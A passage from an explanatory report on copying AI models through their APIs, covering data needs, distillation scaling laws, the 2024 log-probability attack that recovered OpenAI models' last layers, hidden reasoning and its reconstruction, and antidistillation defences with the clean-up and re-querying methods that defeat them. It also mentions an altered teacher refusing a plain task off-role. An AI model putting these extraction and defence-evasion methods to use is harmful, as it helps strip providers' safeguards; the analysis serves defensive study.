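The single-subject runs also show why copying a model broadly takes more answers. The student trained only on mathematics improved in science, from 29.3 to 53.2, but its programming average fell from 17.3 to 10.9. A copier who wants several abilities can't rely on answers in one subject to teach them all.

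Still, a better recipe can replace a lot of data. The project released four datasets in turn, and students of the same size trained on them scored as follows on AIME 2025:

| Examples | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|
| 17,000 | 12.7% |
| 114,000 | 25.3% |
| 1 million | 38.7% |
| 1.2 million | 53.3% |

The last step increased the data by a fifth and raised the score by 14.6 points, slightly more than the gain from the ninefold increase before it. The final recipe used better-chosen questions, took sixteen answers to each, and had QwQ as the teacher. Guha and colleagues found that QwQ taught better than R1, although R1 scored higher on average. A closed model that leads the benchmarks may therefore be no better a teacher than an open one.

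With sixteen answers per question, a copier needs only about 75,000 questions to collect 1.2 million examples, but it still needs 1.2 million exchanges, one for each answer. In small runs on science questions, one, four and sixteen answers per question gave nearly the same results when the total number of answers was fixed, so a copier can repeat questions instead of finding new ones with little loss.

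He can also keep nearly everything he collects. The group generated 63,200 answers, tried various filters that cut them to 31,600, and found none good enough to justify the loss of data. Filtering the questions did help, raising average scores in mathematics and programming by 4 to 6 points over random choice. For mathematics, the group had GPT-4.1-mini, a closed OpenAI model, answer each candidate question, then kept the questions with the longest replies. About 3 million mathematics questions entered that stage, so OpenAI's model, like Anthropic's in the s1 project, may have answered more prompts than the teacher did.

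Finding the recipe took separate experiments. A thousand experiments of 31,600 examples each would require more than 30 million answers if none shared data. But many could share answers, and the recipe is now public, so the next copier can skip most of this work.

These results don't quite overturn the 2023 study, which mainly claimed that imitation can't replace a strong student. The newer students had much better pretraining, and most of the tests measure reasoning rather than recall. The one general test in the OpenThoughts comparison is a multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of specialist questions. The student scored 12.7% on it before training on 1.2 million examples and 10.2% after. This fits the view that reasoning transfers more easily than knowledge, but the evidence is weak because both scores may be close to guessing.

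### A formula for distillation

A general law would let a provider calculate how many tokens a copier needs. Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, fitted one that predicts how well a student will do:

$$L_S = L_T + u\,v$$

The factor *u* depends on how good the teacher is, and *v* on the student's size and training:

$$u = L_T^{-c_0}\left(1 + r^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}, \qquad r = \frac{L_T}{d_1 \tilde{L}_S}$$

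$$v = \left(A\,N_S^{-\alpha} + B\,D_S^{-\beta}\right)^{\gamma}$$

*L<sub>S</sub>* and *L<sub>T</sub>* are the losses of the student and the teacher on ordinary text, so lower is better. *N<sub>S</sub>* is the number of weights in the student, and *D<sub>S</sub>* is the number of tokens it trains on with the teacher. $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss that the same student would reach without a teacher. The remaining letters are constants fitted to many training runs.

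The formula adds a gap to the teacher's loss. The factor *v* shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, so with enough of both the gap closes. If only one of them grows, the other limits how far the gap can shrink, so a small student can stop improving however many answers it gets.

A better teacher lowers the starting point *L<sub>T</sub>*, but it also raises the first part of *u*, which widens the gap the student has to close. The balance between these effects depends on *r*, the ratio that compares the teacher with what the student could do alone, so the strongest teacher may not be the best for a given student. This resembles QwQ's advantage over R1, but the two cases differ too much for the formula to explain that advantage.

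Busbridge and colleagues conclude that distillation beats ordinary training when a teacher already exists or will serve many students, but only up to an amount of computation that grows with the student's size. Beyond that, ordinary training catches up. If someone has to train a teacher for just one student, it is better to train the student directly. Someone copying a model through an API avoids this problem because someone else has already paid to train the teacher.

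But the copier can't use the formula to work out how many answers to collect. It describes pretraining, in which a student starts with random weights and learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The copier starts with a capable student and normally receives only text. *D<sub>S</sub>* also counts tokens of ordinary text, whereas he can choose prompts that expose exactly what his student lacks. And a given fall in average loss doesn't translate into a known number of points on a mathematics or programming test. A provider can still learn from the formula that, in general, returns diminish and the student's size limits what more data can do.

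### When one task takes fifty exchanges

In nearly all these datasets, an example is one prompt and one answer. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples average 1.0 rounds of conversation, and *DeepSeek-R1* notes that this may limit the model in longer exchanges. A growing share of paid use is agent work, in which a model carries out a long task by operating other software.

Suppose an agent has to fix a fault in a program. It asks to read a file, and the user's software returns the contents. It then edits a line, runs a test, reads the error and tries again. Each step is an exchange with the teacher, and the user's software typically sends the whole history with each request. If the task takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the finished record has 100,000 tokens, but the teacher processes about 2.5 million over the 50 requests.

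These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much the count depends on the unit. Ten thousand such tasks would be 10,000 training examples, 500,000 exchanges, a billion tokens of new material and 25 billion tokens of input. If the teacher completed only half the tasks and the copier threw away the failures, the copier would need twice as many exchanges and tokens to get the same number of examples. The copier would also need 10,000 working environments for the agent to act in, which more exchanges alone would not provide.

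A cap on exchanges therefore restricts copying agent work much more than copying mathematics. A limit of 10,000 exchanges would allow 10,000 mathematics solutions but only 200 of these agent tasks. It would also stop an ordinary customer after 200 tasks. A cap on completed tasks would treat the two kinds of work more evenly, but a provider sees requests and often can't tell where one task ends and another begins.

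### Orders of magnitude

The table gives approximate amounts for different breadths of ability. "Measured" means someone trained a student on roughly that amount and tested it, usually with an open teacher. The agent row uses the example above and assumes 10,000 tasks would be enough, which is a guess. The general-knowledge estimate multiplies the 150 million tokens used by Gudibande and colleagues by 1,000, which they suggest is the ratio of pretraining data to imitation data. At their average of about 1,700 tokens per example, that comes to nearly 100 million examples. Someone who knew which facts the student lacked might need far fewer.

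| What the student gains | Answers or exchanges | Tokens | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, when it already knows most of the subject | About 1,000 | Millions | Measured |
| Short factual answers in one format | 6,000 | Not reported | Measured; closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger LLaMA and ChatGPT |
| Much of a chatbot's style | About 10,000 conversations | 20 million | Tokens measured, conversations inferred |
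| Closer resemblance to a small teacher on ten kinds of prompt | 4,000 | Not reported | Measured; a tester could still tell them apart |
| Reasoning across mathematics, programming and science | About 1 million | 4 to 10 billion | Measured |
| Long agent tasks | Hundreds of thousands | About 1 billion, not counting repeated input | Inferred |
| General knowledge missing from its pretraining | Up to 100 million | Up to 150 billion | Inferred |
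| Behaviour indistinguishable from a leading model's | Unknown | Unknown | No measurement |

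## How much less can be learned when reasoning and token probabilities are hidden?

Most experiments so far used teacher models whose full reasoning anyone can read. The leading closed models no longer show their full reasoning and reveal few token probabilities, so the same number of exchanges gives copiers less to train on. Copiers can make up for missing probabilities by collecting more text. Missing reasoning is harder to replace, although recent experiments suggest that copiers can recover much of its value by using summaries and doing further training themselves.

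### One token or the whole distribution

Suppose the text is "Take the tablets with" and the teacher assigns some probability to each of four next tokens, while the student assigns all four the same probability. Training changes the student's score for each token in proportion to a target minus the student's current probability. A copier who can see the teacher's probabilities uses them as the targets, while one who sees only text uses 1 for the token the teacher produced and 0 for the rest.

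| Next token | Teacher | Student | Push from the full distribution | Push if the teacher wrote "water" | Push if the teacher wrote "meals" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.60 | 0.25 | +0.35 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| food | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| milk | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| meals | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.20 | −0.25 | +0.75 |

Training on the teacher's full distribution moves all the student's token probabilities toward the teacher's at once. Training only on the sampled token "water" raises that token's probability too strongly and lowers the probability of "food", which the student already had right. One time in twenty, the teacher outputs "meals", and training on that token moves the student away from the teacher.

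Over many samples these errors cancel. For "water", the average push is 0.6 × 0.75 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.35, the same as with the full distribution. So the student learns the same thing from plain text as from the probabilities, but with a lot of noise. To estimate the 5% for "meals" to within about one percentage point, the copier would need roughly 475 samples of this token. In practice the copier can repeat the sentence far fewer times, because the student also learns from similar sentences, so the advantage of seeing probabilities is much smaller than 475 to one.

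Repeating a query recovers the hidden probabilities of visible tokens, but not the hidden reasoning steps. If a teacher model hides its reasoning and returns only "17", asking again will mostly produce "17" again. Libon and colleagues call reasoning an especially rich training signal because it shows the student model how to break a problem down as well as what to answer.

### What log-probabilities gave away in 2024

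In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) attacked OpenAI's commercial models, with the company's permission, and recovered some of the models' weights. The attack led many providers to restrict log-probabilities.

Before choosing a token, a language model computes an internal list of *h* numbers. Its last layer multiplies that list by a matrix **W** to produce one score for each of the *l* tokens in its vocabulary:

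$$\text{scores}(p) = \mathbf{W}\,g(p), \qquad \mathbf{W} \in \mathbb{R}^{l \times h}, \quad h \ll l$$

Here *p* is the prompt and *g*(*p*) is the internal list. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while *h* is typically a few thousand. Every list of 100,000 scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same few thousand columns of **W**, so all the lists lie in a space with only *h* dimensions.

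For example, if a model has four tokens but only two internal numbers, each prompt gives a list of four scores. After two lists that aren't multiples of each other, every further list is a combination of those two. Anyone who can see the scores can therefore find the model's width, *h*, by counting how many lists it takes before all new ones are combinations of earlier ones. The lists also determine **W**, up to an unknown *h* × *h* matrix that mixes its columns.

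| OpenAI model | Width | Queries and cost to find the width | Queries and cost to find the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | Under 2 million, $1 | Under 20 million, $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | Under 4 million, $2 | Under 40 million, $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found, not published | Under 40 million, $200 | Under 400 million, $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Found, not published | Under 40 million, $800 | Under 400 million, $8,000 (estimate) |

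OpenAI confirmed the widths. For the two GPT-3.5 models, Carlini and colleagues recovered only the width and estimated the cost of extracting the last layer.

The queries were so short that millions of them cost a few dollars. A spending cap would not have helped, but a cap on requests per minute could have. Sending 20 million requests takes three and a half days at 4,000 a minute and almost four years at ten a minute.

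The attack didn't produce a usable model. The last layer is a small part of the whole, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it and no immediate practical consequences of knowing it. But OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive, using measures like those the paper proposes. The attack depended on logit bias, a setting that lets a user raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, and it was ten times cheaper when the user could also see log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues proposed measures that included removing logit bias, forbidding the two features in the same request, and adding noise to the scores. They also considered limiting the number of logit-bias queries for each prompt, but had doubts because the provider would have to pool every user's queries to stop one person from using several accounts,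 which is a privacy risk. The same doubts apply to other limits discussed later.

### Who still shows log-probabilities

OpenAI still returns log-probabilities from some models, mainly when they aren't reasoning. Users on its developer forum report in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* that no reasoning model has offered them since o1-preview, OpenAI's first. According to another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, those two models return them if the user turns reasoning off. In the most recent reports, in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, GPT-5.4 returned the 20 most likely candidates for each token, apparently also with reasoning off. These are users' findings, not company policy, and are a weak guide to OpenAI's later models.

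Google's Gemini models did not support log-probabilities through their OpenAI-compatible interface in late 2025, according to a reply to Jiri_Podivin in the Google developer forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*. The reply doesn't cover Google's own interface. The responses in Anthropic's documentation contain text and an encrypted record of the reasoning, but no probabilities.

Someone copying OpenAI's models can apparently see token probabilities only by switching reasoning off. For a skill such as mathematics, doing so would probably hurt the copy more than seeing the probabilities would help it.

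### How reasoning disappeared from view

OpenAI has hidden the raw chain of thought from users since it released o1-preview in September 2024. It now offers summaries. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented the hidden reasoning as a means of monitoring the model, not for users to read.

Google and Anthropic initially showed their models' reasoning. In early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues could collect Gemini's reasoning through Google's API for s1, but by the end of that year Google returned summaries instead. In June 2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* stated that Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning, while the newer Claude 4 models returned summaries. Customers with a rare need for the full text could ask the sales team.

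Anthropic has since hidden more of its models' reasoning. *Thinking*, its documentation in late 2026, says that no display setting returns the raw chain of thought, and that the newer models omit even the summary unless the developer asks for it. Several of these models may refuse requests to write their internal reasoning into the answer. Anthropic describes prompts of this kind, asking for "complete and transparent reasoning", in the alleged distillation campaigns.

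The stated reason for summaries is "preventing misuse", but Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says more specifically that the company encrypts reasoning to prevent distillation. It also announces stricter rules on how software may send the encrypted reasoning back during a long conversation. On four models the rules apply only to API accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. On its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, they apply to everyone.

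*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) says all three companies stopped showing readable reasoning because of the same worry about competitors, and also because reasoning can contain private or harmful information and can reveal how a model's refusals work.

### What users and researchers lose

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* that visible reasoning helps people follow, check and learn from a solution, and that a short summary removes useful intermediate steps. A user who gets a wrong answer with the working can look for the mistake, but from a summary he may learn only that the model "set up the equations and solved them". The researchers propose rewriting the reasoning so that it still serves readers but teaches a student model less.

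Anthropic also bills customers for all the reasoning tokens, even when it returns none of them, so they can't check the bill against the text they receive.

Hiding the reasoning deprives safety researchers of evidence. Some of them study whether a model's written reasoning shows signs of deception, or whether it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. With a closed model, they now read a summary, which Anthropic says a different model writes. If a suspicious step is missing from the summary, they can't tell whether the first model never wrote it or the second model dropped it. They can still study the full reasoning of an open model such as R1, but their findings may not hold for Claude or GPT.

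Providers can reasonably answer some of these criticisms. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, and that reasoning can contain private information, which encryption keeps out of shared or leaked transcripts. It also argues that a student trained on Claude's reasoning can gain dangerous abilities without the safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) supports the general point, reporting that distilled models often lose the teacher's safety training. The developer's own staff can still monitor reasoning that is hidden from users.

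The argument about safeguards is strongest where a closed model can do something dangerous that open models can't. It is weak for competition mathematics, since anyone can already train on R1's reasoning. Monitoring doesn't help outside researchers, who would have to trust the company's account of what it found.

### Answers, summaries and full reasoning compared

Jiang's student model did less than half as well in mathematics when trained without the teacher's reasoning. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, compared more kinds of output, including reasoning that another model had reconstructed.

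They first used R1 as the teacher, because its full reasoning is available for comparison. They trained two students, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on different parts of R1's output for 10,000 questions in mathematics, science, programming and logic. They then tested both students on MATH-500 and JEEBench, which has harder problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics.

| The student trained on | Qwen, MATH-500 | Llama, MATH-500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
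|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 71.2% | 42.1% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| Answers | 61.0% | 44.0% | 21.6% | 17.2% |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0% | 45.8% | 24.0% | 18.2% |
| Reconstructed reasoning and answers | 71.8% | 50.2% | 36.3% | 24.2% |
| Full reasoning and answers | 72.2% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 23.8% |

Training on answers alone helped Llama little and made Qwen worse. Zhang and colleagues think the original Qwen was already tuned for MATH-500, which would explain why even training on full reasoning barely raised its score there. JEEBench is more informative for Qwen, which gained about 15 points on it from full reasoning and lost about 7 from answers alone.

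For the fourth row, another model, trained on output from an open model much weaker than R1, wrote plausible reasoning to fit each question, summary and answer. This reasoning didn't need to match R1's to be useful. Qwen scored 36.3% on JEEBench with it and 43.7% with R1's full reasoning, so it gave about half the gain, though Zhang and colleagues describe it as matching full reasoning. Without summaries, Qwen scored 29.7%, barely above where it started, so most of the gain on this test depended on the summaries.

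Llama's programming score fell whatever data it was trained on, including full reasoning, and Qwen's rose by at most about 4 points.

The group then used GPT-5.4 mini, a closed OpenAI model. Qwen scored 1.6% on JEEBench when trained on the model's summaries and answers, compared with 27.6% when trained on the answers alone. Adding summaries can't have removed any information, so Qwen most likely learned to imitate their form, announcing steps without carrying them out. A copier who saw this would drop the summaries or process them first, so the lower score isn't much of a defence.

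Reconstruction raised Qwen's score to 31.6% when the reconstructing model had learned from the weak open model, and to 43.7% when it had learned from R1. Training directly on R1's own reasoning, with nothing from OpenAI, also gave 43.7%, and R1 is slightly better at this test than GPT-5.4 mini. The 31.6% is better evidence that Qwen learned something from the closed model, because training on the weak model's own reasoning gave only 19.7%. The study did not test a teacher far ahead of every open model, which is the case providers worry about most.

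Collecting 10,000 answers and summaries from GPT-5.4 mini cost $173.28, and the reconstruction needed no more calls. More queries continued to help:

| Queries to GPT-5.4 mini | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 67.0% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 77.6% | 43.7% |
| 15,000 | 80.8% | 44.5% |

(The paper's main comparison gives 76.0% for 10,000 queries on MATH-500.)

*Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* finds summaries more useful. Its main comparison uses reasoning that models revealed in their visible replies. Students trained on this reasoning scored 2.09 times as high as students trained on answers and 1.25 times as high as students trained on summaries. They reached 96.7% of the score that the true internal reasoning gave. These ratios suggest that answers gave a little under half the score that true reasoning did, and summaries a little over three quarters. Both papers find that answers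 alone teach far less, but they disagree on how much a summary adds when the copier uses it unaltered.

### More queries, or a lower ceiling?

All of these scores were measured just after the student models had finished copying. A company trying to build a strong model would probably then train it further with reinforcement learning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested whether the missing reasoning still matters after this further training.

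The teacher was a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, and the student was a Llama model with 3 billion. One copy of the student trained on the teacher's full reasoning, and another trained on reasoning that a weak model had expanded from summaries. The second copy did worse at first, but after reinforcement learning the two scored essentially the same on two mathematics tests, MATH-500 and Minerva. Both beat a student that went straight to reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, a set of easier problems, the expanded summaries sometimes made the student forget more.

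The experiment gave a similar result with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, two closed models whose full reasoning the group had obtained for comparison. The experiment also included Gemini Flash 3.6, but the group couldn't measure what the student had missed because it didn't have that model's full reasoning.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a method only if the student sometimes finds it. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation makes a student more likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, even when its average score stays fairly low. Reinforcement learning then makes those occasional successes reliable. A rough reconstruction of the teacher's reasoning can be good enough for distillation, even if it contains mistakes or differs from what the teacher wrote.

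Hiding probabilities mainly raises the number of exchanges a copier needs. Hiding reasoning limits how good a copy can get if the copier simply fine-tunes on the answers. Training on 10,000 of R1's answers made Qwen worse, and there is little reason to expect that 100,000 would make it good. If the copier can reconstruct the reasoning and run reinforcement learning, most of that limit seems to disappear, at least for small student models in mathematics. This takes extra computing, which a query cap doesn't restrict, and none of these experiments measures how many extra exchanges it would take to reach the same score. A provider therefore can't yet say that hiding reasoning makes a cap of 10,000 exchanges as strict as a cap of 1,000 with the reasoning visible.

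The protection may last longer in subjects such as legal advice, where no program can check the answer and reinforcement learning therefore has less feedback to use. Javaheri and colleagues tested only mathematics. They expect their result to extend to long agent tasks, where the user sees many intermediate outputs as well as the final one, but they have not tested this.

Some reasoning is also part of what the customer asked for. A mathematician who requests a proof needs every step, and a copier can make the same request. The Frontier Model Forum gives a similar example in which a copier asks a model to explain how it grades an answer, including its criteria and how it spots errors, and then trains on the explanation. Hiding the model's private reasoning does not hide these steps and explanations, and removing them would make the answer less useful to everyone.

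## Can answers be altered so that they teach a rival less but serve users as well?

A provider can't hide reasoning steps that its customers have asked to see, but it could alter the text so that a person can still follow the argument while a student model learns less from it. This method, called output perturbation, has worked in experiments where the copier trains on the answers exactly as received. It has done much worse when the copier cleans up the answers first or asks again for the ones that came out wrong.

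### Choosing tokens that set a student back

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that others have tested most. At many points in an answer, a language model has several acceptable next tokens. The method steers the teacher towards those that would make a student trained on them worse at some task, such as mathematics.

The provider can't know which student the copier will use, so it picks an open model as a stand-in, the proxy student. It also picks a set of test problems and measures the proxy's loss on them, ℓ. In principle it could then try out every possible next token by training the proxy on that token for one small step and checking how the loss changes:

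$$\Delta(x) = \ell\big(\theta + \eta\,\nabla \log p(x;\theta)\big) - \ell(\theta)$$

Here *x* is the candidate token, θ is the proxy's weights, and η is the step size. A positive Δ means learning this token harms the proxy. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, though, the provider would need 100,000 training steps and 100,000 tests for every token the teacher writes.

Savani and colleagues avoid this with a shortcut from calculus. For a small step, Δ is proportional to the inner product of the gradient that makes the token more likely and the gradient that raises the loss. An inner product is the same in either order, so the provider can swap the gradients' roles. It moves the proxy once in the direction that raises its loss, then measures how the probability of every token has changed.

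1. Before serving any customers, the provider computes *g*, the gradient of the proxy's loss, and saves a second copy of the proxy shifted slightly along *g*. This copy is a little worse at the task.
2. At each point in an answer, it runs both copies on the text so far. A token that the worse copy finds more likely gets a positive score:

$$\hat{\Delta}(x) = \frac{\log p(x;\theta + \epsilon g) - \log p(x;\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

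3. It adds this score, multiplied by a strength λ, to the teacher's own log-probability and draws the next token from the result:

$$\tilde{p}(x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p_{\text{teacher}}(x) + \lambda\,\hat{\Delta}(x)\right)$$

ε is a small fixed number, and τ is the temperature, the usual setting for how random the answers are. When λ is 0, the teacher's answers are unchanged. Raising λ harms the student more and also moves the teacher's answers further from what they would have been.

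The earlier example, "Take the tablets with", shows the trade-off. The scores in the third column are invented, and τ is 1.

| Next token | Teacher | Score | Altered, λ = 0.5 | Altered, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.60 | −1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| food | 0.25 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| milk | 0.10 | +1 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| meals | 0.05 | +2 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

At the lower strength "water" is still the favourite. At the higher one, the teacher's least likely choice has become its most likely.

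The method has less effect where the teacher is confident. If the teacher gave 99% probability to the correct answer to a multiplication problem and 1% to a wrong one with a score of +2, the higher strength would raise the wrong one to only 7%. Libon and colleagues found that, in practice, the teacher's preferred token changed more often where the teacher was uncertain, and that irrelevant words tended to appear at the start of the reasoning and between paragraphs.

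### What the method cost the teacher

Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of problems. The teacher was a 7-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, the proxy was a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, and the student was a 3-billion-weight Llama model. Antidistillation sampling pushed the student below its untrained score while the teacher's accuracy was 70%. Raising the temperature, which also makes the answers worse training data, did this only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. The proxy and the student came from different families, so the harm seems to carry over between models, although one pair is weak evidence.

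Still, 70% accuracy is a serious loss for honest users. Libon and colleagues put the fall in the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K at about 20 points, which means that users would get three wrong answers in ten instead of one. The same change lowered the student's accuracy by about 40%.

Marking only the final answer also overstates how well the method serves users, because it misses faults in the reasoning. In one of Savani and colleagues' examples, at about 71% teacher accuracy, the teacher is asked about a painter's monthly sales. It repeats the word "fiber" in its reasoning, declines to help with painting charges because its role is to provide XML-RPC requests (a way for programs to call each other), and then solves the problem correctly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) calls this "anti-distillation hacking" and reports that the teacher sometimes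 switches language in the middle of an English problem.

If a provider hid its model's reasoning, users wouldn't see the nonsense in the altered version, but neither would the copier, so the alteration would be pointless. For the leading closed models, the method would have to alter the visible answer, which is what customers pay for.

### Other ways to alter an answer

DOGe, a method by Li and colleagues (2025), fine-tunes the teacher itself, so the provider does not have to run a proxy for every token. The provider would, however, have to keep an unaltered version for customers it trusts.

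Other groups rewrite the reasoning. Ding and colleagues' method, PART, removes the teacher's self-talk, such as "hmm" and "wait". The reasoning remains nearly as useful to readers, but a student model trained on it may be less likely to check its work. Ma and colleagues (2026) also rewrite the teacher's reasoning. One approach in this line of work instructs a language model to produce reasoning that is less useful for distillation, and another changes tokens afterwards to raise a proxy model's loss.

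A copier who notices altered text can discard or repair it, and most people would notice a page of "fiber". *Hiding in Plain Sight* therefore takes detection into account. It treats defence as a game between provider and copier, and alters only a few influential parts of the reasoning so that the rest stays coherent.

Libon and colleagues point out that all these methods were tested against the same weak attacker, who asks each question once and trains on the unedited answers.

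### Nine simple changes

Jiang also assumed that opponent, but compared changes that any provider could make without a proxy. He applied nine of them to the same 10,000 answers from a 14-billion-weight Qwen teacher and trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen student on each version. He scored the models on MATH-500, the programming test HumanEval+, and MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that an AI judge marks out of 10. The last column gives the average fall in the teacher's scores, which is what honest users would lose.

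| Change to the answers | Student, MATH-500 | Student, HumanEval+ | Student, MT-Bench | Loss to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 5% of answers deliberately wrong | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| 15% wrong | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 5.2% |
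| 30% wrong | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| Cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Cut off at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |

Paraphrasing the teacher's answers had no consistent effect on the student, and the heaviest paraphrasing gave the best mathematics score in the table. Jiang argues that a paraphrase which keeps the meaning also keeps what a student learns from it, but presents this as an observation about one pair of models, not a general rule. Paraphrasing also damaged the teacher's programs, lowering its score on them by 9 to 12%.

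Deliberate errors hurt users more than they hurt a rival copying the model. When 30% of the answers were wrong, the teacher's own mathematics score fell by nearly a quarter, while the student trained on those answers lost about one point. The s1 student also improved, although nearly half of the solutions it was trained on were wrong.

Removing the working was the only change with a large effect, but that effect is hard to interpret because the teacher's own MATH-500 score also fell, from 78.4% to 12.6%. Deleting the working from a finished solution shouldn't make a right answer wrong, so the procedure probably removed many of the answers too. Some of the student's decline may therefore have come from training on damaged answers. A commercial model that reasons in private and then answers doesn't lose answers this way.

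Most of the other differences could be chance. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so the gap between 91.5% and 93.9% is four problems. Jiang's ten experiments also don't include a test of the student before training. In Zhang and colleagues' work, a Qwen student of the same size scored 71.2% on MATH-500 without any new training, more than Jiang's student scored after training on unaltered answers. If Jiang's student had little mathematics to learn from the teacher, a defence could not have prevented much learning.

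### Cleaning up and asking again

Libon and colleagues gave antidistillation sampling a harder test by letting the copier do more work. They kept Savani and colleagues' three models and used 5,231 GSM8K questions. They looked mainly at five strengths of the method at which the teacher still answered at least 70% of questions correctly.

They began by removing repeated passages, which the method often produces. This needs no further queries and no knowledge of the defence. In the original test, the student scored below its untrained level at the higher strengths, but after the clean-up it scored above that level at all five strengths. When they also had another language model delete the noise, the student lost only about one point of accuracy for each point the teacher lost. Not every kind of clean-up helped, and one made the student worse.

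The copier was then allowed to ask a question again when the answer was wrong. With a budget of about 10,500 queries, twice the number of questions, the student almost recovered its normal accuracy at the three mildest strengths. Letting the copier prefill the start of each answer added about five more points. With a large enough budget, prefilling removed nearly all the damage at all five strengths. When an answer begins normally, the teacher's next tokens are more predictable, so the method changes fewer of them.

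At much higher strengths, asking again rarely produced a usable answer, but a provider could hardly sell such a service. At one of these strengths, only 67% of the questions got a correct answer within 16 attempts.

A copier can also improve his results without more queries. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Allouah and colleagues let the student give more weight to the answers it is likely to learn most from. Libon and colleagues report that antidistillation defences were significantly less effective against this student than earlier tests had suggested. Javaheri and colleagues tested distillation defences, including antidistillation sampling at three strengths, and conclude that such defences easily break after reinforcement learning.

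These results probably share a cause. Altering answers relies on readers skipping stray words that a student model would train on. A copier who edits or filters the text before training removes much of this effect, and the provider can't see him do it. But the tests of antidistillation sampling used small models and school mathematics, where the copier can check each answer against a key. Subtler changes in subjects without an answer key would be harder to remove, and nobody seems to have tested them against a determined copier.

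### Honest users have to ask again too

Someone who relies on an altered model for correct answers must repeat some questions as well. Libon and colleagues use this to decide how many queries a fair test should allow the copier. Their matched-utility budget is the number of questions multiplied by the average number of attempts that an honest user needs to get a correct answer. If *a<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that the altered teacher answers question *i* correctly on each attempt, then

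$$Q_{\text{matched}} = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{1}{a_i}$$

Suppose the teacher is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 45% on the other half, for an average of 70%. The easy questions take 1.05 attempts on average and the hard ones 2.22, so the overall average is about 1.6. For 5,231 questions, that comes to some 8,600 queries. (These accuracies are only an illustration.)

With this budget, the student recovered nearly all its normal accuracy at the higher of the five strengths. Libon and colleagues probably set the budget too low, because they counted only questions the teacher solved within 16 attempts. So a copier didn't need to ask more often than an honest user would.

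The comparison overstates how well honest users can spot wrong answers. The copier had the correct answers and so knew when to ask again, but someone who wants legal advice, or help with a calculation he can't do himself, may never notice that an answer is wrong. He would use fewer queries than the formula predicts and act on more mistakes.

### Noise that repetition can average away

In *Caliber*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated more exactly how many extra queries repetition requires for a different kind of interface, which returns a score for every possible answer. An image classifier may do this for its labels, and a language model for the options in a multiple-choice question. Their method adds random noise to the scores, but only for accounts the provider already suspects.

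The same noise can ruin one model's answers and barely touch another's, because models produce scores on different scales. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the noise with *S*, the median gap between a model's top two scores:

$$v = \frac{\sigma^2}{S^2}$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. They then fit a curve relating *v* to accuracy, so the provider can choose how much accuracy to leave a suspect, say 75% of the model's normal level, and look up how much noise to add. On eight language models, the resulting accuracy missed the target by 1.4% on average.

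The noise is positive as often as negative, so a copier can reduce it by repeating a query and averaging the scores. After *M* repeats, the noise that remains is at least *v*/*M*, whatever method he uses. To bring it down to a level *v*<sub>use</sub> that he can tolerate, he needs

$$M \geq \frac{v}{v_{\text{use}}}$$

If he wants a sixteenth of the original noise, he has to ask about that input 16 times.

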